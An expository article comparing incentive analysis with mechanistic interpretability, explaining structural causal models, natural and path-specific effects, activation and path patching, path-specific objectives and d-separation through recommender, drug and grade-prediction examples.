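# Transfer of Causal Modelling Skill Between Incentive Analysis and Interpretability

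## Incentive analysis, interpretability and the causal models they share

Incentive analysis and mechanistic interpretability are both areas of AI safety research. Incentive analysis uses causal diagrams to determine what an optimal agent would want to know, respond to or influence. A researcher draws the system, its objective and its surroundings as a graph of causes and effects, then uses the graph to work out, for instance, whether a program that recommends posts could get more clicks by changing its users' opinions. Mechanistic interpretability ("interpretability" for short) is the study of how a trained network's internal computations produce its outputs. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe it as reverse engineering and contrast it with black-box methods, which look only at how outputs vary with inputs.

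Incentive analysis and much of interpretability rest on the same mathematics, the structural causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Anyone deciding what to study or whom to hire may therefore want to know whether fluency in causal models of agents' incentives gives someone a head start in interpreting networks, and whether interpretability research does the same for analysing incentives. Psychologists use *transfer* to mean the effect of skill learned in one setting on learning or performance in another. Transfer can be negative, when habits from the old setting get in the way. Shared definitions make some positive transfer likely, but applying definitions is only part of either job, so it helps to know exactly how much the two fields share.

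### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes and outside noise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which introduced two of the central definitions of incentive analysis, follows Pearl in listing four components. These are *endogenous* variables, which the model explains; *exogenous* variables, which stand for everything it leaves out; one function for each endogenous variable; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. No variable may depend on itself, even through a chain of others, so the graph has no loops. All the randomness is in the exogenous variables, so fixing their values determines every other variable.

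The recommender is one of the paper's running examples, and three variables are enough for it: the posts shown (*D*), the user's opinion (*O*) and the clicks (*U*). Posts affect opinion, and posts and opinion both affect clicks. To have something to calculate with, suppose that *D* is 1 for political posts and 0 for apolitical ones, and that a noise variable *S* is 1 for a suggestible user and 0 for anyone else. The numbers here are invented:

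*O* = *D* × *S*

*U* = 1 + *D* + 3 × *O*

A suggestible user who sees political posts becomes polarised (*O* = 1) and clicks five times. A user who is not suggestible clicks on political posts twice. Every user clicks on apolitical posts once.

An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the function that sets *X* with a fixed value, and the variables that depend on *X* change accordingly. (A *soft* intervention substitutes a different function instead of a constant.) Under do(*D* = 1), every user sees political posts, and opinions and clicks adjust. Under do(*O* = 1), every user becomes polarised but the posts stay as they were, because an intervention does not change the causes upstream of it. Observing that a user is polarised is evidence that the user saw political posts and is suggestible, but polarisation set by an intervention is not evidence of either.

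A nested counterfactual is the value an outcome would take if one variable were set to what it would have been under another intervention. Suppose the recommender currently shows apolitical posts, and we want to know how many clicks it would get if it kept showing them but each user held the opinion that political posts would have produced. Everitt and colleagues write this quantity U_{O_d}, where *d* is the hypothetical post. It is four clicks for the suggestible user (1 + 0 + 3) and one for the other user. The plain intervention do(*O* = 1) would give four for both, because it also polarises the user whose opinion political posts would not have changed. The nested version isolates the effect that posts have through opinion. A full switch to political posts would gain four clicks from the suggestible user, three of them through the change of opinion. Incentive analysts use this quantity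 to define an instrumental control incentive, and interpretability researchers compute close relatives of it by activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a network into another.

### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability, using a language model's refusal of harmful requests as its worked example. The recommender example gives matching questions for incentive analysis.

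| Level | Incentive analysis | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do users with polarised opinions click more? | Do certain activations predict that the model will refuse? |
| Intervention | How many clicks would follow if the recommender switched to political posts? | Does overwriting those activations change how often the model refuses? |
| Counterfactual | This user saw political posts and clicked five times. How many clicks would apolitical posts have got? | The model complied with this harmful prompt. What change in its activations would have made it refuse? |

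The order matters because evidence from a lower level cannot settle a question at a higher one. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives the example of predicting what would happen if a shop doubled its prices. Past sales records alone are not enough, since customers would react to the new prices, but an experiment would answer the question. An experiment on a drug, however, cannot show how the patients who took it would have fared without it, because nobody can go back and withhold it from them.

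A full SCM, on the other hand, determines the answers at all three levels, as *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes. The method for counterfactuals has three steps, which *Causality*, a primer for incentive researchers by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, illustrates with a garden sprinkler. The same steps work for the user in the table. The first step uses the observation to update the noise. Only *S* = 1 gives five clicks, so the user is suggestible. The second step intervenes, here with do(*D* = 0). The third step recomputes the number of clicks with the noise held at its updated value, which gives one click.

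Incentive analysts move between the levels more than their diagrams might suggest. Whether an observation would be valuable to an agent is a question about association, and Everitt and colleagues point out that their results on it hold even if the arrows in the diagram are not causal. But they need causal arrows and counterfactuals to determine what an agent would respond to or influence.

### Causal influence diagrams and policies

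An ordinary SCM cannot represent a choice, because it already gives every endogenous variable a function. Someone analysing an agent wants to find out which function would be best for the agent to adopt. A causal influence diagram therefore adds two kinds of node to a causal graph: decision nodes, which stand for what the agent chooses, and utility nodes, which stand for what it tries to maximise. Arrows into a decision node, unlike other arrows, show what the agent observes before it chooses. In the recommender's diagram, *D* is a decision, *U* is a utility and *O* is an ordinary variable. Influence diagrams were first used to help people make decisions. Everitt and colleagues used them instead to predict the behaviour of systems that training has optimised for an objective.

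Adding functions and noise turns the diagram into an SCM in which every variable except the decision has a function. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its decision from what it observes (plus some noise of its own, if it chooses at random). Adding a policy gives an ordinary SCM, to which everything above applies. If half the users are suggestible, the policy "always show political posts" gets 3.5 clicks per user on average, and "always show apolitical posts" gets one. A policy is optimal if no other has higher expected utility, so this recommender's optimal policy is to show political posts. An analyst can establish this before anyone trains the recommender. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses this formalism to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

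Agents also complicate the idea of an intervention. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions to which the agent can adapt its policy from those that come too late for it to adapt. A recommender's policy adapts if the company changes how it counts clicks and then retrains it, but not if the company makes the change after deployment. An interpretability researcher who alters activations in a trained network is always making the late kind of intervention, because the weights stay fixed. Several incentive concepts instead assume that the policy can adapt. For example, the value of an observation to an agent is found by comparing the best policy with the observation to the best policy without it, and the two may be quite different. Someone from interpretability who pictures one fixed system with a part changed will get this comparison wrong.

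### A transformer as a structural causal model

Most interpretability research on language models concerns the transformer, the network design behind them. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several *attention heads* that work side by side and bring in information from earlier tokens, and a second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), that processes each position on its own. Both parts add their results to the running vector. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of how a language model with 7 billion parameters recalls facts, this is

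zˡ = zˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where zˡ is the running vector after layer *l*, aˡ the contribution of attention and mˡ that of the MLP. The running vector goes by the name of the *residual stream*, a term familiar from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer the network rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities.

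All of this fits the definition of an SCM. The endogenous variables are the activations, which are the numbers and vectors the network computes internally while it processes an input, and the logits at the end. The weights fix the function that computes each variable from its direct causes, the activations that feed into it. There are no loops, because computation runs from lower layers to higher ones and never from a later token back to an earlier one. The input takes the role of the exogenous variables, and the researcher supplies their distribution by choosing a set of prompts (McGrath and colleagues used 1,209). The researcher intervenes by overwriting an activation and letting the rest of the computation proceed. McGrath and colleagues write, "The compute graph is the causal graph". This SCM describes the network's own arithmetic. They caution, importantly for newcomers from incentive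 analysis, that they are not claiming the network contains a causal model of the world or reasons about causes.

A network is also an unusual case for Pearl's top level, counterfactuals, because the input is its only outside variable. Joshi and colleagues place ordinary activation patching at the level of intervention, arguing that a true counterfactual would require inferring the hidden factors behind one particular run and holding them fixed. This looks too strict for claims about raw activations. When a language model produces text deterministically (with its "temperature" set to zero), the prompt is the only thing to hold fixed, and the researcher has it. Running the same prompt again with one activation changed shows what would have happened in that particular case, which could never be observed for Pearl's patients. Beckers (2025) makes the corresponding point about prompts in *Large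 Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*: everyone agrees that to learn what a deterministic model would have answered to a different prompt, one runs that prompt. Opinions divide only when the model samples its words at random, because the random draw is then part of what happened, and it is debatable whether to hold it fixed.

The objection of Joshi and colleagues is stronger when the claim concerns a concept. "The model would have refused had it represented the request as harmful" refers to a variable that is not in the list of activations. A researcher has to propose which activations carry it, and may be wrong. Their pilot study suggests that papers often make one kind of claim when their evidence supports only the other. Of 185 claims in 50 interpretability papers, 53.5 per cent used language that implied a higher level than the method reached, typically by reporting an intervention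 as showing what a component "encodes" or as finding "the" circuit. The figure is rough, because language models classified the claims and the share falls to 47 per cent if the mildest cases are treated as convention. Training in causal inference ought to help people catch this kind of error, whichever field they learned it in.

### Where each field starts

An incentive analyst builds the causal model from the system's design: what it will observe, what its training will reward, and what its outputs can affect. Incentives are useful for prediction partly because one can study them without fully understanding a system's internal workings, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues observe in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. However, the conclusions are only as good as the causal graph. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) likewise characterises the method as describing what an agent has an incentive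 to do *given* a causal graph. *Agent Incentives* concedes that the causal relationships must be known, but replies that they often follow from the designers' own choices. This reply is fair for some arrows in the graph, such as the one from clicks to reward, which designers choose, but weak for others, such as the one from posts to people's opinions, which depends on how people respond.

An interpretability researcher starts with a complete causal model but doesn't know what most of it means. McGrath and colleagues call this almost the opposite of most real-world causal analysis. They know every function exactly, down to the individual parameter, can read all the variables at once, and can run long chains of interventions quickly. The nested counterfactual was purely imaginary for the recommender's user, who would have to see one kind of post but hold the opinion produced by another. In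 a network, it is a routine experiment: run the network on two inputs, save an activation from one run and insert it in the other. However, interpretability researchers do not start with a short list of meaningful variables like the incentive analyst's three named nodes, and they hope to find one. McGrath and colleagues settled for whole layers as their unit, which they said was probably too coarse. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes researchers' hypotheses about a network's algorithm as a second, high-level causal model to be checked against the network itself, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers a theory of how the two should correspond.

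The definitions carry over, but some of the working habits do not. An incentive analyst learns to look for missing paths, because the absence of a path from decision to opinion to clicks rules out an incentive. In a transformer, nearly every component has some path to the output, since each adds to a residual stream that later layers read, so the researcher needs to know how much effect each path has. McGrath and colleagues found that knocking out one layer usually affected only a few later ones, which the graph alone could not have shown. Interpretability researchers, in turn, are used to settling questions by experiment, which they cannot do when the system does not exist yet.

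The two kinds of model can still describe the same system. In the recommender's diagram, the trained network is the function at node *D*, which maps what the system observes to the posts it shows. Interpretability studies how the network computes that function. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues give the network's internals their own node in an influence diagram. They treat the internals as the decision and the system's behaviour as its consequence, because different feedback in training would have produced different internals but would not have changed how behaviour follows from them. Neither formalism guarantees that the function at *D* is optimal. Incentive analysis derives its conclusions for the best available policy, but training may have produced a different one.

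## Indirect effects through a variable or along a path

A cause often affects an outcome through several routes. Political posts may attract clicks because they are interesting and because they change readers' opinions. A single word in a prompt may affect a language model's answer through hundreds of attention heads. Incentive analysts and interpretability researchers both want to know how much of an effect goes through a particular route, and both use definitions that Pearl developed using examples from medicine and employment law.

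### Pearl's three effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) considers a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To measure the drug's direct effect, a researcher can fix everyone's aspirin intake and compare treated with untreated patients. The indirect effect, which works through the aspirin, is harder to isolate. Fixing aspirin intake blocks it, and fixing any other variable would not block the direct route while leaving the aspirin route open. A year earlier, Pearl had concluded that the idea of an indirect effect had no operational meaning.

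The solution was to withhold the drug but give each patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken on the drug. Any change in health then comes from the aspirin alone. This is a nested counterfactual. Write *X* for the cause, *Y* for the outcome and *Z* for the mediator, the variable in between. Let x′ be the reference value of the cause and x its new value. Then Y_{x′, Z_x} is the outcome if the cause stayed at x′ but the mediator took the value it would have had under x. With E for the average over patients, the effects of changing *X* from x′ to x are:

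Total effect = E[Y_x] − E[Y_{x′}]

Natural direct effect = E[Y_{x, Z_{x′}}] − E[Y_{x′}]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y_{x′, Z_x}] − E[Y_{x′}]

Natural effects differ from *controlled* effects, for which the experimenter sets the mediator to one chosen value for everybody. Indirect effects have no controlled version. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug, and the drug does nothing alone. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter gives the patient aspirin with or without the drug.

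In linear models, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in other models they may not. In general, the total effect of going from x′ to x equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of going back from x to x′.

The definitions also describe changes that disable one arrow in the causal graph, which no intervention that sets a variable to a value can do. For example, if a manufacturer stops the drug from causing headaches, people still get headaches for other reasons. Pearl's other examples include a firm that bluffs a competitor into thinking it has made a decision, so that only the competitor's reaction takes effect.

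### Instrumental control incentives

In incentive analysis the cause is the agent's decision *D* and the outcome is its utility *U*. Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X*, in a context pa (the things the agent observes before it decides), by the condition that for every optimal policy π

E_π[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π[U | pa]

The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from following the policy. The left-hand side is the utility it would expect if it made the same decision but *X* behaved as though the decision had been *d*. They note that, in Pearl's terms, this is a natural indirect effect from *D* to *U* via *X*, and it is present under all optimal policies. The reference value is the policy's own choice, and the new value is *d*.

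The formula does not specify which *d* to try. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by much the same group, explicitly requires that, for every optimal policy, the two sides differ for at least one alternative decision in at least one context that can occur.

The definition uses a nested counterfactual because a simpler one was too broad. Under the simpler definition, an agent has an incentive to control anything it would like to set, so a chess program has an incentive to control its opponent's immediate resignation, which it cannot bring about. The nested version lets *X* vary only in ways that some decision would produce. In the paper's running example, a lecturer who cares about test results decides whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer can have a control incentive on attendance, which the decision affects, but not on student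 illness, even if the lecturer would prefer students to be healthy.

In a simplified recommender, every user is suggestible, so *O* = *D*, and clicks, counted from some baseline, are *U* = *D* + 2*O*. Political posts (*D* = 1) give 3 clicks and apolitical posts (*D* = 0) give 0, so the optimal policy is to show political posts. If *D* stays at 1 but *O* takes the value it would have under *D* = 0, utility falls from 3 to 1, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. The natural indirect effect of changing *D* from 1 to 0 is therefore −2. The natural direct effect is −1, since apolitical posts shown to a user with polarised opinions give 2 clicks instead of 3. Because the model is linear, the two effects add up to the total effect of −3.

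The condition requires only that the two sides differ, so it can also hold when the agent's influence on a variable lowers its utility. If *U* = 3*D* − 2*O*, the recommender still does best with political posts (1 against 0), but it would get 3 if those posts didn't affect opinions. By the definition, it has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though its influence on opinion reduces its clicks. Everitt and colleagues' informal reading is that if the agent could choose its influence on *X* separately from its other effects, the choice would matter, which is true whether that influence raises or lowers utility.

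### The same calculation inside a network

The same equations could describe a tiny neural network, with *D* as the input, *O* as an activation and *U* as the output. On input 1 the network returns 3. If we rerun it on input 1 but overwrite *O* with its value from a run on input 0, it returns 1. This procedure is called activation patching, the unpatched run on input 1 is called the clean run, and the run on input 0 is called the corrupted run. The arithmetic is the same, but the result now describes how a network computes its output instead of what an agent stands to gain.

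In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to gender bias in the language model GPT-2. One of their prompts was "The nurse said that". They measured bias by dividing the probability of *he* as the next word (3.1 per cent) by the probability of *she* (22.4 per cent), which gives 0.14. When they replaced *nurse* with *man*, the ratio rose to 13.1. They expressed the total effect as a proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept *nurse* in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains *man*. To find the direct effect, they put *man* in the prompt but held the neuron at its value for *nurse*.

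Vig and colleagues could rerun the network at will, so they needed none of the extra assumptions that medical researchers make to estimate natural effects. For the neurons, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. For the attention heads, they used longer sentences from two existing test sets, Winobias and Winogender. For example, "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" can continue with "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer. They changed *she* to *he* and patched each head's attention weights, which determine how much the head draws on each earlier word.

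A few components accounted for most of the effect. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. About 4 per cent of the neurons matched the effect of all the neurons. The bias evidently came from training, because the total effect on the profession prompts was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights. The effect was also concentrated in a few heads in two other left-to-right language models, but results were mixed for models such as BERT, which fill in gaps in a sentence.

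Vig and colleagues' conclusion that neurons amplify one another depends heavily on how they measured effects. They drew it from GPT-2 small, where the neurons' separate indirect effects added up to 4.0 but patching all the neurons at once gave an effect of 112.3. Much of this gap may arise because they measured effects as changes in the ratio of *he* to *she*. A neuron that adds a fixed amount to the logit of *he* multiplies this ratio, so contributions that add up inside the network multiply in the measurement. A hundred neurons that each raised the ratio by 4 per cent would have separate effects adding up to 4, but together they would raise it about fiftyfold.

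For similar reasons, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour measuring the difference between two logits. They point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. An incentive analyst rarely has to choose a measure, because the agent's objective already fixes the scale of *U*.

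### Two directions of patching

With *U* = *D* + 2*O*, the size of the effect doesn't depend on which run receives the patch. Patching the clean *O* into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 2, as much as the opposite patch lowered it. But suppose that opinion matters only to people looking at political posts, so that *U* = *D* + 2*DO*.

| Input *D* | Value of *O* | *U* = *D* + 2*O* | *U* = *D* + 2*DO* |
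|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (clean run) | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 (corrupted *O* in the clean run) | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 (clean *O* in the corrupted run) | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 (corrupted run) | 0 | 0 |

Patching the corrupted *O* into the clean run still lowers the output by 2. Patching the clean *O* into the corrupted run now changes nothing, because 2*DO* is zero whenever *D* is zero. A researcher who tried only the second patch would conclude that *O* does not affect the output. Both experiments measure a natural indirect effect, but from different reference values.

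Heimersheim and Nanda call the patch into the clean run *noising* and the patch into the corrupted run *denoising*. Noising *O* tests whether the network needs the right value of *O* when everything else is correct, while denoising it tests whether the right value is enough when everything else is wrong.

Logic gates illustrate the difference between noising and denoising. If a component fires only when both of its inputs are correct (an AND gate), noising either input breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it. If one correct input is enough (an OR gate), denoising either input restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other is still correct. Transformers contain both arrangements. A head that relies on an earlier head resembles an AND gate, while backup heads, which take over when another head fails, resemble an OR gate.

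Denoising can also miss parts of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron restores the answer because its clean value already reflects everything computed before it. Denoising the head does not restore the answer, because the network still has the wrong word in place of "Peace", so someone who relied on denoising would miss the head.

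Vig and colleagues compared the two directions on Winobias for the attention heads of a trained model, because the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total effect only if the directions agreed. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of zero, and it accounted for 78 per cent of the variance. The directions agreed well on average, but with enough scatter that they could give different results for a single head.

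The optimal policy supplies the reference value, so an incentive analyst does not choose a direction. With *U* = *D* + 2*DO*, the best decision is still *D* = 1, and replacing *O* with its value under *D* = 0 lowers utility from 3 to 1, so the incentive is present. If the optimal decision is treated as the clean run, this replacement is noising.

Like noising, the definition can therefore miss a cause when another cause is sufficient for the same effect. Suppose a user clicks once if the post is political, the user's opinions are polarised, or both, and otherwise does not click. The optimal policy is to show political posts, and resetting the user's opinions would leave the number of clicks at one. So there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though the recommender polarises every user and polarisation alone would have been enough to produce the click. A researcher who has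 learned from patching to distrust a null result from noising has reason to distrust this one.

### Effects along a single path

Patching a variable changes everything that depends on it. If attention head A feeds the output both directly and through head B, patching A combines the effects of both routes. Pearl defined *path-specific effects* to separate such routes. The researcher selects some of the arrows in the graph and modifies the model's equations accordingly. Inputs that arrive along selected arrows respond to the new value of the cause, and all other inputs keep the values they would have had under its reference value. The total effect in this modified model is the path-specific effect.

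An equivalent method is to give each path its own copy of the cause. The recommender has two paths from posts to clicks, so we use a copy D₁ for the direct path and a copy D₂ for the path through opinion. The additive model becomes *U* = D₁ + 2D₂, and the model with the interaction becomes *U* = D₁ + 2D₁D₂. The four rows of the table above are the four ways of setting D₁ and D₂.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, do the same for networks. In a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to a running total, the output for input x is

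f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each path to the output, so they label the copies separately:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Changing x₃ alone shows the effect of the path that runs through both layers. In a model with no randomness, this is exactly Pearl's path-specific effect.

Path patching is slightly older. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find out how GPT-2 small supplies the missing name after a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the right name, Mary, a higher probability than John in 99.3 per cent of such prompts. For the corrupted run, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which kept the grammar but removed the information needed to identify the right name. Then, for each attention head, they changed only the signal that reached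 the output without passing through another head, and measured how far the right name's logit still exceeded the wrong name's.

Patching three late heads sharply reduced the difference, and further tests showed that these heads copy names from earlier in the sentence. Patching two other heads increased the difference, so those heads normally work against the right answer, like the recommender whose influence on opinion reduces its clicks. Wang and colleagues then patched the paths from earlier heads into the name-copying heads and found four heads that steer the copying away from the repeated name, John. Their full account has 26 heads in seven groups.

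Patching whole heads would have shown that the steering heads and the copying heads both matter, but not that one group works through the other. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this problem in general terms. Component A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B receives A's signal and strengthens or cancels it. A researcher can distinguish these cases by patching the direct path from A to the output, but not by patching whole components.

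Path patching can also test a finished explanation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state a hypothesis as a list of the paths that matter, feed an unrelated input through all the others, and check whether the output stays the same. They tried this on *induction heads*, attention heads that help the model continue a repeated pattern. For example, if "Nathan" appeared earlier in a text, they help the model follow a later "N" with "athan". Elhage and colleagues had explained this mechanism using two heads. The first marks each token with the token before it, and the second uses these marks to find what followed the current token last time.

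In a small two-layer model, the paths in the simplest version of this explanation accounted for 28.2 per cent of the induction heads' effect. The three parts of the explanation had scored 64, 49 and 53 per cent when tested separately. Including further paths through the first layer raised the combined figure to 48.6 per cent. The explanation identified the right heads but left out more than half of their effect, which would have been hard to notice without measuring it.

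The number of paths grows quickly with the size of a network, so testing them one by one takes a lot of computation in large networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, traces *attribution patching* to this problem. The method uses the network's gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. A variant scores individual connections. The estimates still differ between noising and denoising. In the model *U* = *D* + 2*DO*, the gradient of *U* with respect to *O* is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, as the exact patches would suggest.

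### Training an agent to disregard a path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses path-specific effects to change what an agent learns to do. It focuses on *delicate* parts of the environment, such as people's political beliefs. It is hard to write down a good reward for these, and an agent that influences them on purpose can easily do harm. The method trains the agent as if its influence through beliefs did not count, rather than rewarding it for producing the right beliefs.

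The designer first picks a default action and works out how the delicate variable would behave if the agent took it. Training then scores every other action as though the delicate variable had behaved that way. In the recommender, let apolitical posts be the default, and suppose that political posts put users off but the change in opinion outweighs this, so *U* = 2*O* − *D*. An ordinary agent shows political posts because they score 1 and apolitical posts score 0. Under the path-specific objective, *O* stays at 0, so political posts score −1 and the agent shows apolitical ones.

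With the earlier formula, *U* = *D* + 2*O*, the path-specific objective scores political posts 1 and apolitical posts 0. The agent therefore shows political posts, just as an ordinary agent would, and its users become just as polarised. Under this objective the agent has no instrumental control incentive on opinion, so the change in opinion is only a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that influence without an incentive behind it is unlikely to do harm. They know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

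In the experiments, an agent in a small simulated world is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point for taking the long way round and 10 for the short way, but to take the short way it must push a person off the path into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent with a path-specific objective, trained as if the person always stayed on the path, goes the long way round. But if this agent sometimes acts at random and knocks the person in by accident, it then takes the short way, because it still responds to unplanned changes in the delicate variable.

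They also ran a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed users the same topics.

Several earlier proposals are special cases. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user's original preferences, which amounts to holding the delicate variable at its starting value. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate what would have happened under a policy that the designer trusts. In either case, the designer has to estimate a path-specific effect, which experiments in the real environment cannot determine without further assumptions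 once the agent acts over more than one time step.

### How the uses differ

Path-specific objectives and path patching follow the same recipe, up to the last step.

| Step | Path-specific objective | Path patching |
|---|---|---|
| Choose two values of the cause | A candidate action and a default action | Two inputs to the network |
| Choose the paths | Those that avoid the delicate variable | The connections under study |
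| Send one value along the chosen paths and the other along the rest | Compute utility as if the delicate variable had followed the default action | Compute the output from a mixture of activations |
| Use the result | Train the agent to maximise it | Compare it with the unpatched output and leave the weights alone |

A designer who finds an unwelcome path through incentive analysis can change the objective before training, whereas a researcher can only use patching on a network that already exists. Knowing how to compute an indirect effect does not help much in deciding which variables are delicate or which default action to trust.

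Instrumental control incentives also differ from patching results in that an incentive is either present or absent, while patching measures the size of an effect. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results from causal graphs do not show which of two incentives is stronger. In a network, a researcher learns little from knowing only that a component has an effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that if they required every unimportant component to have exactly zero effect, they had to count nearly all components as important or restrict themselves to very few inputs. They instead report effect sizes and accept explanations that leave out some of the behaviour.

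Averaging can also hide an effect. The condition for an instrumental control incentive compares expected utilities, so opposite effects on different people may cancel. If polarisation gained two clicks from half the users and lost two from the other half, and the recommender could not tell them apart, it would have no such incentive on opinion even though polarisation changed everyone's behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this in their main measure by taking the absolute size of the change on each input before averaging. They sometimes want effects to cancel, for instance to remove a model's general preference for common words, but they warn that cancellation can make a poor explanation look good.

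The most important difference for predicting behaviour is that the incentive must be present under *every* optimal policy, while patching examines one trained network. If the recommender also had a third option, cat videos, which get 3 clicks from everyone and don't change opinions, political posts would still get 3 clicks under *U* = *D* + 2*O*, so both choices would be optimal. A recommender that shows cat videos gets its clicks without influencing opinion, so there would be no instrumental control incentive on opinion. Training could still produce a recommender that shows political posts, and two of its three clicks would come from changing people's opinions.

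## Reading an optimal agent's incentives from a graph

Patching traces effects forward from a cause, so it gives little practice in reasoning about information, which can also travel backwards along an arrow. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, Mr Jones reads the weather forecast before deciding whether to water his lawn. Changing the forecast but leaving the sprinkler as it was would not affect the grass. The forecast is still worth reading, because the weather affects both the forecast and the grass. To work out what an optimal agent would want to know, respond to or control, an analyst has to follow both information and effects, often with only the graph to go on.

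### An example and a rule for following information

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions but doesn't want the model to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. The model observes each applicant's gender and high school. Among these hypothetical applicants, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The graph has three parts:

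race → high school → education → grade → accuracy

gender → predicted grade ← high school

predicted grade → accuracy

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility.

Pearl's rule for following information through such a graph is *d-separation*. It determines whether a path between two variables carries information, given a set *Z* of variables whose values we already know. The path may follow arrows in either direction. A *chain*, such as race → high school → education, carries information unless we know the middle variable. Once we know a student's school, we learn nothing more about their education from their race. The same is true of a *fork*, such as predicted grade ← high school → education. A *collider*, where two arrows meet, blocks information until we know the middle variable. In grade → accuracy ← predicted grade, we learn nothing about the grade from the prediction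 through this path until we know whether the prediction was right.

A set of variables *Z* blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in *Z*, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor anything downstream of it is in *Z*. *Z* also blocks any path that starts or ends in *Z*. If *Z* blocks every path between *X* and *Y*, it d-separates them, written *X* ⊥ *Y* | *Z*, and they are independent given *Z* in every model with that graph. If *Z* leaves some path open, they are dependent given *Z* in at least one such model.

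### What an agent would gain from knowing

An observation is *material* if the agent's best achievable expected utility would fall without it. *Value of information* extends this idea to variables the agent doesn't observe. The analyst adds an arrow from the variable to the decision and compares the agent's best achievable expected utility with and without the arrow. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a game in which a player scores one point for guessing how a fair coin has landed. Seeing the coin first raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, so the information is worth 0.5. The definition does not cover consequences of the decision, because the added arrow would create a loop.

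To test for value of information on the graph, write Pa^D for the agent's observations and U^D for the utility nodes that its decision can affect. An observation *X* is *nonrequisite* if

*X* ⊥ U^D | (Pa^D ∪ {*D*}) \ {*X*}

In words, *X* carries no further information about that utility once we know the decision and all the other observations. Otherwise *X* is *requisite*. The conditioning set must leave out *X*. Everitt and colleagues point out that a 1999 version of the test, taken literally, conditions on *X* and so would wrongly classify the high school as useless.

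Gender has two paths to accuracy. Conditioning on the decision, the predicted grade, blocks the first path, gender → predicted grade → accuracy. The second path runs from gender to the predicted grade, back to high school, and then through education and grade to accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it lets information through, but conditioning on high school blocks the path at the next step. Gender is therefore nonrequisite. High school is requisite because nothing in the conditioning set blocks its path through education and grade to accuracy.

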